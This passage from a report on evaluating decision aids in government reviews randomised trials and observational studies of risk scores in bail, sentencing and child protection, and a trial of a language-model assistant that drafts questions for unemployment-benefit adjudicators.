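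$$G_{\text{AI}} + U_{\text{AI}} = G_{\text{no AI}} + U_{\text{no AI}}$$

Rearranging this gives the change in unnecessary detentions:

$$U_{\text{AI}} - U_{\text{no AI}} = G_{\text{no AI}} - G_{\text{AI}}$$

In other words, if judges with the AI release fewer harmless people, they must be detaining correspondingly more of them. The change in the misclassification rate is therefore

$$M_{\text{AI}} - M_{\text{no AI}} = (F_{\text{AI}} - F_{\text{no AI}}) + (G_{\text{no AI}} - G_{\text{AI}})$$

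and every term on the right comes from people whom the judges released. An invented example with 100 arrestees in each arm shows how this works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 16 | 9 |
| Released, did not offend | 64 | 51 |
| Detained | 20 | 40 |

Offending among released people falls from 20 to 15 per cent, as in the earlier example. But for every 100 cases, judges with the AI release 13 fewer people who stay out of trouble, so they must have detained 13 more people unnecessarily. They also release 7 fewer people who go on to offend, which leaves a net increase of 6 errors per 100 cases. The misclassification rate is unknown. It could be anywhere from 16 to 36 per cent without the AI and from 22 to 42 per cent with it, but the difference is always 6 points.

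The two errors need not count equally. If an unnecessary detention is $\ell$ times as bad as an offence by a released person, the second bracket is multiplied by $\ell$. In the example, the AI helps only if $\ell$ is below 7/13, meaning that an unnecessary detention is less than about half as bad as an offence.

The method requires that the advice affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells an arrestee that the software predicts another crime, the remark itself might change what the arrestee does. The method also requires that advice in one case not influence decisions in others.

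### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

The cancellation doesn't work for an AI deciding alone, because the AI doesn't decide alone in either arm of such a trial. But the analysts know what the AI would have recommended in every case. Where the judge released the person, they also know whether a recommendation to release or detain would have been right. Where the judge and the AI would both detain, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison.

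Some of the people the judge detains would have been released by the AI, and no one can observe whether they would have offended. Analysts can calculate the result twice, first assuming that all of them would have offended and then that none would have. The true result lies between the two, and the range is narrow if the judge rarely detains people whom the AI would release. A single figure would require further assumptions or a third arm of the trial in which the AI decides, which the law may forbid.

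### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation, which the judge can follow or not. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. Some arrestees pay and go free, so one possible error here is unnecessary cash bail rather than unnecessary detention.

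During the trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every eligible case, but their software let them print the results only for even case numbers (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The case number was visible to everyone at the hearing, so anyone there could notice if a printout was missing. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family.

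The analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial.

| | Judge without printout | Judge with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
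| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout clearly changed decisions, since agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. It changed who had to post cash bail much more than how many people did. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each arm, so an evaluator who looked only at the totals would have seen almost no effect.

Yet Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in misclassification, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white arrestees. Counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) published in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, make it possible to repeat the calculation for new crimes. Of the people with signature bonds, 211 offended and 494 did not when the judge had no printout, compared with 202 and 503 when the judge had one:

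$$\left(\frac{202}{948} - \frac{211}{943}\right) + \left(\frac{494}{943} - \frac{503}{948}\right) = -0.0107 - 0.0067 = -0.0174$$

That is 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. But a simple 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 fewer errors to 5.5 more, so a worthwhile improvement and moderate harm both remain possible. By the same calculation, a trial would need about 4,000 cases in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change. Results for small groups are even less certain. Only 154 of the 1,891 arrestees were non-white women, which is one reason to choose the groups in advance and plan the size of the trial around them.

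The tool alone recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. Because the judge did not release 89 people whom the tool would have released, the difference in misclassification can only be placed within a range, which is about 19 points wide in the arm without printouts. Combining both arms narrows the range. Ben-Michael and colleagues still showed that the tool alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail. They found no significant difference in the share of cases in which a released person offended.

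Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how much weight an unnecessary cash bail gets relative to an offence by a released person. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better only if the unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes, so with equal weights the judge was clearly better only for violent crimes. The tool was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an older language model given the same inputs as the tool, was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, or about any model that can read the police officer's account.

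### Changed decisions and unchanged outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report, covers all 30 months of the trial. Decisions again moved towards the recommendations. For example, among arrestees with a new-crime score of 5, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But the share of arrestees involved in new criminal activity did not differ significantly, at 28 per cent in cases with a printout and 27 per cent in cases without one. The printout also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. An evaluator who measured only agreement with the recommendations would have found that the judge was using the tool, and might have concluded that it was working.

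Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The tool may not have been good at telling high-risk from low-risk arrestees in Dane County, and bail may have had little effect on how they behaved. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few offences.

This also exposes a weakness in the misclassification measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person would also have offended on cash bail. They acknowledge that their measure ignores what happens under cash bail, and that including it would require stronger assumptions. A judge could therefore make fewer "errors" without preventing any crime. Before testing a tool, an agency should ask whether the decision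 the tool informs can change the outcome.

The trial has other limits. It tested one instrument, and one court commissioner heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, so it shows little about how other judges would respond. Greiner and colleagues report that this commissioner believed he was getting better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout, and some people appeared in both arms after repeat arrests. Both could make the two arms more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. (Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case, which helps with repeat arrests but not with guessing.)

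The assumption that the tool's advice influences behaviour only through the bail decision is also doubtful. Arrestees attended the hearings, and the commissioner usually mentioned the tool when announcing a decision. When he referred people for supervision without setting a level, staff used the level the tool recommended if there was a printout, and otherwise used their own judgement.

Some of the outcomes also did not quite match the commissioner's aim. Wisconsin law allows a judge to set bail only as high as needed to make the person return to court, and in practice the commissioner concentrated on the risk of a missed hearing. Missed court dates are therefore a better test of his judgement than new crime, but they did not improve either.

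A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. An agency planning a trial should agree in advance what it will do until the results arrive, and which results would make it stop using the tool.

### What weaker designs can show

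Some agencies can't randomise cases, or want cheaper evidence first. The alternatives answer narrower questions or need stronger assumptions.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User survey | Whether staff like the tool and say they use it | Opinions need not match results |
| Before and after | Whether outcomes changed around the launch | Other changes at the same time |
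| Threshold | The effect on cases close to a cut-off score | Little about cases far from it |
| Old cases re-decided | How advice changes judgements of the same file | No real consequences, and some outcomes are still missing |
| Staggered rollout | The effect across offices that start at different times | Offices that start early may differ from the rest |

The Dane County commissioner called the assessment the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. When Greiner asked how he would react if it turned out to have had no effect on outcomes, he said he would be "astonished". A survey would have shown that he was satisfied. Surveys are useful for finding out whether a printout is readable, but not whether it helps.

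A before-and-after study in the same county would have mixed the tool's effects with those of several other reforms. Shortly before the launch, the court cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, and the county later introduced mandatory text reminders for people under supervision. Either change could reduce time in jail or missed hearings even if the risk score had no effect. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, but the study measured the tool together with related policy changes. Lowder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, matched 2,631 assessed defendants to others without an assessment, which can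 make the groups more alike but can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

A threshold study uses a rule that treats similar cases differently. In Allegheny County, the software can preselect an investigation at a score of 18 but not at 17. Families with these scores should be much alike, so a jump in investigations at 18 would show the effect of preselection. It would not show how the score affects a family at 5, and the comparison fails if staff can raise a score to reach 18.

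Asking officials to decide old cases again, with and without the AI's advice, puts nobody at risk. Researchers can give several officials the same file to measure how consistent their decisions are, and can include files on which they know the AI is wrong. The Los Angeles debt study used case files in this way, with law students as the reviewers. But a file omits much of what an official would see and hear in a live case. And if the original judge detained someone, researchers still can't know what that person would have done if released.

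A staggered rollout comes closest to a trial if offices start in random order. Offices still waiting for the tool are the comparison group, and every office eventually gets it, which may make the plan easier to accept. If managers let the most eager offices go first, better results there may reflect better staff rather than the tool. The cancellation method of Ben-Michael and colleagues can also work without randomisation, but only if the recorded facts account for every relevant difference between cases with and without advice.

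## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Much of the best field evidence on whether risk scores improve officials' decisions comes from American courts and child-protection agencies. The results are mostly disappointing in courts and more encouraging in child protection. They conflict less than they seem to, because the largest bail study compares judges who have a score with the score alone, while the child-protection trials compare staff who have a score with staff who do not.

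### Bail judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended detaining the defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of the total, and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

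A judge may override the software because they want to release more people than its designers did, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If judge $j$ releases a share $R_j$ of defendants, the software could release the same share by starting with the lowest scores:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{score}}(R_j)$$

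Here $M_j$ is the share of people released by the judge who miss court or are arrested again, and $M_{\text{score}}(R_j)$ is the same share for the people the software would have released. If $\Delta_j$ is positive, the judge's overrides worsened the choice of whom to release.

Selective labels are a problem here because the judge detained some of the people whom the software would have released. But the city assigns cases to judges almost at random within each shift, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Misconduct among the people they release is therefore close to what it would be if everyone below that score were released, and the researchers extrapolated from it to estimate that rate. The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. With simple best-case and worst-case assumptions instead, the share of judges who do worse than the score could be anywhere from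 0 to 98 per cent.

With the extrapolation, misconduct among people released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the score at the same release rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The study includes no judges working without the score, so it can't show whether the score helped them, and those who did worse than the score might have done worse still without it.

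The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the software about as often and for defendants with similar records. To test whether they were using information that the score leaves out, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the score's data alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model, but the better judges outperformed it, which suggests that their extra information helped.

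The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on aggravating circumstances. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and money.

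Letting only the better judges override the software would be hard in practice, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who the better ones are, even with about 600 cases each. It is easier to estimate the share of a court's judges who override well.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges who pass sentence also consider how much punishment a person deserves, and this affected how they used a risk score in Virginia. The state introduced the score for nonviolent felony cases in the early 2000s to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but they detected no gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

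In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those who narrowly received one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations to divert. They also seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, so incarceration fell for people with low scores but rose for people with high ones, and the total did not change.

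If judges were now locking up riskier people, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and some of their estimates showed a rise of about one point. They tested three explanations:

- Judges had another aim. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous adult incarcerations. But judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency, and they went on sparing many defendants under 23 despite their high scores. This explanation has good support.
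- Prison might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up. The data pointed the other way for up to seven years after sentencing.
- The score might predict poorly. Even a model that the researchers built themselves explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, though it could still sort many defendants by risk.

After judges in Virginia began receiving the risk score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. So although overrides limited how much the score could improve public safety, it is hard to call every one of them a mistake.

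The score's influence also faded over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. An evaluation of only the first year could therefore have overstated the score's lasting effect.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders made sentencing in rape cases more lenient, although the rules allowed judges to use it only to justify longer sentences. The chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences became about 24 per cent shorter. Several judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends damages a judge far more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges from political criticism when they gave lighter sentences.

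Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because they reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. Public pressure can also make judges more severe. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

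### How strong the court evidence is

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the evidence and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Earlier simulations had raised hopes of larger effects. They report that one influential study estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 per cent, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent. But that simulation replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, whereas real courts give judges a score and let them decide.

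The most favourable figures in their review come from a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019). Risk assessment was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). The first figure would bring an incarceration rate of 40 per cent down to about 30. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. The trial in Dane County, which used randomisation to isolate the score's effects from those of other reforms, found no significant improvement.

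Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see little sign that judges rely too much on the scores, given how often judges override them. But in the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' overrides made decisions worse.

### The Colorado trial

The most detailed evidence that a score can help comes from a large county in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial there covering 4,681 children, who were named in 2,832 reports to a child-protection hotline between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of the households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. They had no score for the other half. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

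The tool came from the team behind the Allegheny score, but it did not recommend or preselect a decision. Workers did not have to use it, though their notes record the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. The score summarised the family's history, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves, and they knew it contained nothing about the new allegation. Their training stressed that state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and that a long history can't justify an investigation if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

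Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that research has linked to maltreatment.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −69 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | −16 | 0.34 |
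| Substance exposure or abuse | 79 | −34 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | 0.59 |

All six outcomes fell, and the index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$). Grimon and Mills had specified the outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, though other methods gave similar results. The widely quoted 21 per cent fall in injury admissions has a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The largest effect was a 60 per cent fall, or about 20 children, in the share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index, but this comparison was not planned in advance. The results are good evidence of a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

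### Fewer mistakes with the same number of investigations

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of children whether or not the teams could see the score. More surprisingly, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it, although they chose different children at every score level.

The best evidence that the score improved the teams' choices comes from the families they did not investigate. Among children in these families, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the score, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Random assignment made the two groups of households alike at the start, and no investigator visited these families after the first report, so less harm in the group with the score would mean that the teams were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on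 about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with the score, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

Grimon and Mills propose that the score, by summarizing the family's history, let the team focus on what the score left out, particularly what was new in the allegation. The notes offer some support. Mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points ($p = 0.059$), and words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points ($p = 0.039$). These changes are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves, so the mechanism remains a plausible conjecture.

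The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. That fits the proposed mechanism, but children in such cases came to more harm to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent.

### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills write that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. They base this on a calculation of what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The trial did not test decisions made by the score alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score.

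They applied this rule to the group without the score. Where the team and the rule agreed, the child's actual outcome could stand. Where the team had investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that leaving the family alone would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For a child whom only the rule would have investigated, they reduced the recorded harm $y_i$ by an assumed benefit $B$, but never below the lowest possible value $y_{\min}$:

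$$\text{harm under the rule} = \max(y_i - B,\ y_{\min})$$

Grimon and Mills repeated this comparison for a range of assumed benefits from an investigation. Teams with the score did better than the rule unless an investigation was assumed to do an implausible amount of good, but the difference was not statistically significant. Synergy in reducing harm is therefore likely but not proven. The evidence on who would be investigated is firmer. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

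They also asked whether the county should at least require an investigation at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when it did. A mandatory rule might have caught many of these children before the tool was introduced, but workers who could see the score seem to have caught most such children without one.

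### Where the score pulls harder

In Northampton County, supervisors used a risk score to decide which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to the score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. With access to the score, officials increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

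This is a second randomised result in favour of a score, but later reports are harder to interpret than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report, so placement alone could reduce later reports. That reduction would count as a success only if those children needed to leave home. In Colorado, hospital visits fell but the number of later reports did not change significantly, and Grimon and Mills regard reports as a noisy measure of children's welfare.

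Allegheny County's score has also moved decisions closer to its assessments of risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compared referrals before and after the score's launch. The share investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among referrals with a score high enough that closing them needs a supervisor's approval, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest.

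A software fault then unintentionally tested whether workers were simply obeying the scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores on the screen were too low or too high. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as in cases with the same true score and a correct display. If they had been following the screen, they would have investigated less. They presumably noticed the danger in the call or in the records, which they could still read. But they tended slightly to follow the software when it wrongly required a supervisor's approval to close a case.

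The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that made an investigation more likely. Still, the fault is a real example of the kind of error that some information overlap helps staff catch.

### Racial disparities

The evidence from child protection so far does not support the fear of many opponents that risk scores will increase the scrutiny of Black families. Findings differ on whether the scores reduce racial disparities or leave them unchanged.

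In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the risk-scoring tool was launched. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) found a reduction. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. That gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent. Among referrals with the same score and similar circumstances, it shrank by 48 per cent, from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap in removals from home also roughly halved, though in the stricter of two comparisons this reduction was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

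Rittenhouse and colleagues had many more referrals and a longer study period, which may explain why they detected a change. Two of the three disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. Their design assumes that nothing else at the time affected the treatment of Black and white families differently. The overall screening gap narrowed in the first year and then widened again, but the improvement lasted among high-scoring referrals. Since investigations of high-scoring families rose after the launch, the gap seems to have narrowed partly because the county investigated more white families. Readers who object to the amount of surveillance, and not just its distribution, may not consider that progress.

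The Colorado result is more striking but less certain. When teams could not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The difference nearly disappeared when teams could see them. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm between Black and other children also appeared to shrink, as did those by ethnicity, sex and income, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported that the changes were highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software problem and withdrew it.

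Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened in Northampton County. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that they widened across Virginia as a whole, but disparities did increase in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An evaluation that checks only the software for bias would miss this difference in leniency.

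### The objection to predicting removals

The scores in Allegheny County and Colorado predict removal from home, so critics object that they partly forecast what the authorities will do. If an agency has been too quick to remove children from certain families, a model trained on its records will give similar families high scores. Research from another setting, cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, gives this worry some basis. It found that calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

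Defenders of the score reply by pointing to outcomes that the agency doesn't control. Among Colorado children whose teams couldn't see the scores, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern held across the main racial, ethnic and income groups, so the score does carry information about harm.

This evidence answers the claim that the score predicts only the agency's behaviour, but the score can predict both that behaviour and harm to children. Two children in equal danger may still receive different scores because one family has had more contact with the agency, and most of this score's predictive power comes from past contact. The calculation for the Colorado score used alone suggests that this concern is justified, because the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families would not have reduced harm to those children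 more than the teams did. Hospital records also have gaps, since neglect often leaves no injury and some parents avoid hospitals.

The objection is a stronger argument against letting such a score make an agency's decisions than against showing it to staff who know what it measures.

### Why the results differ

The bail study and the Colorado trial differ in almost every way that might matter.

| | Bail judges | Colorado teams |
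|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Judges with the score against the score alone | Teams with the score against teams without it |
| Information outside the score | Details of the charge, housing, a pretrial officer's warnings | The entire new allegation |
| Who decides | One judge, usually before the hearing | About five workers, who must agree |
| Time | Hearings generally under five minutes | Nearly three-quarters of discussions under 15 minutes |
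| What the software provides | A score and a recommendation | A score only |
| Outcome | Missed court dates and new arrests | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment |

Private information is probably the most important of these explanations, and the best supported. The better bail judges seem to have outperformed the score by using facts it lacked, and the Colorado tool's designers deliberately left workers with facts the tool didn't use. But the weaker bail judges had the same extra facts and used them badly. No trial has varied how much officials know beyond the score, so there is evidence for this explanation within each setting, but it hasn't been tested directly across settings.

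The idea that group discussion improves decisions made with risk scores is closer to conjecture. A team may notice when one member gives too much weight to an out-of-state address or a recent bad case. Larger teams in Colorado showed greater gains in equity on some measures but no clear difference in harm, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. None of these studies compared a team with a single worker using the same score.

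The effect of time pressure is also untested. Both groups had to decide quickly, so time pressure alone cannot explain why one did well. A summary of a family's history may be more useful to people who would otherwise spend their few minutes searching for it. If so, the discussions might have become shorter, but their length did not change significantly. Workers may instead have used the same time differently.

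The choice of outcome matters. Virginia's judges were partly trying to be lenient with young people, which counts as error when only reoffending is measured. The law gave the bail judges narrower aims, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results under several definitions of misconduct, so a mismatch between the judges' aims and the measured outcome is less likely to explain their apparent errors. In child protection, hospital visits are closer than removals to the harm the agency is trying to prevent.

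It is also unclear how much the number itself contributed in Colorado, because seeing any score may have prompted workers to think about the family's history. The act of checking for a score cannot explain the benefit, since workers in both groups did that. A temporary fault hid the score for about one in nine children in the group with access, and those children did no better than the group without access. A county could test whether the number matters by giving some teams the score and others a one-page summary of the same records with no prediction. If the summary worked as well, the county could use it instead and avoid the dispute over what the score predicts.

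## Language models in government casework and office work

A language model could write the one-page family summary that a county might use in place of a risk score. Government offices already use language models for similar work, and for drafting questions, searching policy documents and answering everyday queries. In studies, officials mostly like the models. Fewer studies have measured whether the work gets better or faster, and their results are mixed.

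### The Colorado unemployment-benefits trial

When someone claims unemployment benefits in Colorado, an adjudicator at the state's Department of Labor and Employment has to establish why the job ended. The claimant gives one account and the former employer may give another, so the adjudicator often sends further questions to one or both. If a claimant mentions in passing that the workplace felt unsafe, the adjudicator needs enough detail to judge whether that was a legally valid reason to quit. This fact-finding can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own spreadsheets of questions, which they copy and adapt for each claim.

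Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this step and tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. One language model reads the claim and the employer's reply and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses topics or types instructions, and a second model drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Claimants' data could not leave the department's computing environment, so the researchers used a small open model, Llama-3 8B. They trained it on questionnaires written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

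Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator drafted questions for ten claims a week and used the assistant every other week, starting with or without it at random. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without. This produced 788 drafts (one adjudicator was promoted midway and did not finish). The software recorded how long each draft took.

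Six reviewers, mainly from the department's quality assurance team, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing where either came from. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had originally sent, or a draft by the AI alone.

| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI, adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
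| Adjudicator with AI, AI alone | Adjudicator with AI | 202 | under 0.001 |
| AI alone, original questionnaire | AI alone, 54% to 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone, original questionnaire | Adjudicator alone, 56% to 26% | 105 | 0.001 |

The assistant did not improve the average draft. It saved an average of four seconds a draft, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjudicators followed up 87 per cent of claims with or without the assistant, but when they sent questions, they asked slightly more with it (4.3 instead of 3.8).

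All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool very or somewhat useful and said they would use it regularly or sometimes. Five rated its draft questions very good or excellent, but only four thought it saved them time.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The AI's drafts were better than the department's old questionnaires, but adjudicators working without AI beat the old questionnaires by a wider margin. Magesh and colleagues describe the AI's improvement as significant, though a p-value of 0.1 misses the usual threshold. Something about the trial other than the AI had improved the work, which is a common problem with before-and-after comparisons. If the department had only compared the AI's drafts with the old questionnaires and then surveyed users, it would have had a good case for buying the tool.

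Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators, whom the department did not choose at random, may have been better than the average author of the old questionnaires. They also worked without a backlog and had the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (a Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations. The second is the most useful to a manager, because a department could put the information on one screen without any AI.

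Editing is a simpler explanation for the lack of time savings. Adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time and almost never discarded it completely. Their edits improved the drafts, but on complicated claims the editing took about as long as the AI had saved. The frequent editing is reassuring about overreliance, though the adjudicators used the AI for just a few weeks and knew that others would examine their work.

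Two of the adjudicators may have benefited. They said that the assistant often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the assistant but just as good with it. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tool could make adjudicators more consistent and help inexperienced staff. That is plausible, but the researchers grouped people by their survey answers, not by experience, and a result from two people is weak evidence, even with a very small p-value.

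They also expect the tool to help in a backlog, when a department has to hire many new staff. The trial had no backlog or new staff, so it did not test this. Drafts from a stronger model might also need less editing than those from Llama-3 8B, which dates from 2024. Because the claims were old, nobody answered the new questions. Reviewers judged only which draft looked better to send, so no one knows whether any of the drafts would have led to quicker or more accurate decisions.

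The debt-case assistant in Los Angeles raised accuracy, but its users were newly trained law students checking papers against fixed requirements. Colorado's adjudicators already knew their job, and their task of drafting good questions is more open-ended. Either difference could explain why only the Los Angeles assistant helped.

### Models that decide when facts are missing

The Colorado assistant drafts questions, and an adjudicator decides whether to send any. If an adjudicator instead asks a language model whether a claimant is eligible, the model has to detect when the file lacks the information needed to answer. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 250 questions based on Colorado's unemployment law and the department's training materials. They removed one to four facts that a competent adjudicator would need from 56 per cent of the questions,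 so the right answer to those was "inconclusive".

In one example, an employer citing budget constraints cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, when the local rate for the job is $32 to $38. The worker quits within a week. Under the official guidance, adjudicators should consider whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of job or only to this worker, even though the worker seems to have a strong case.

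The researchers gave four AI systems each question along with the relevant law and guidance. They first simply asked for a clear determination, then gave three of the systems detailed instructions to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing.

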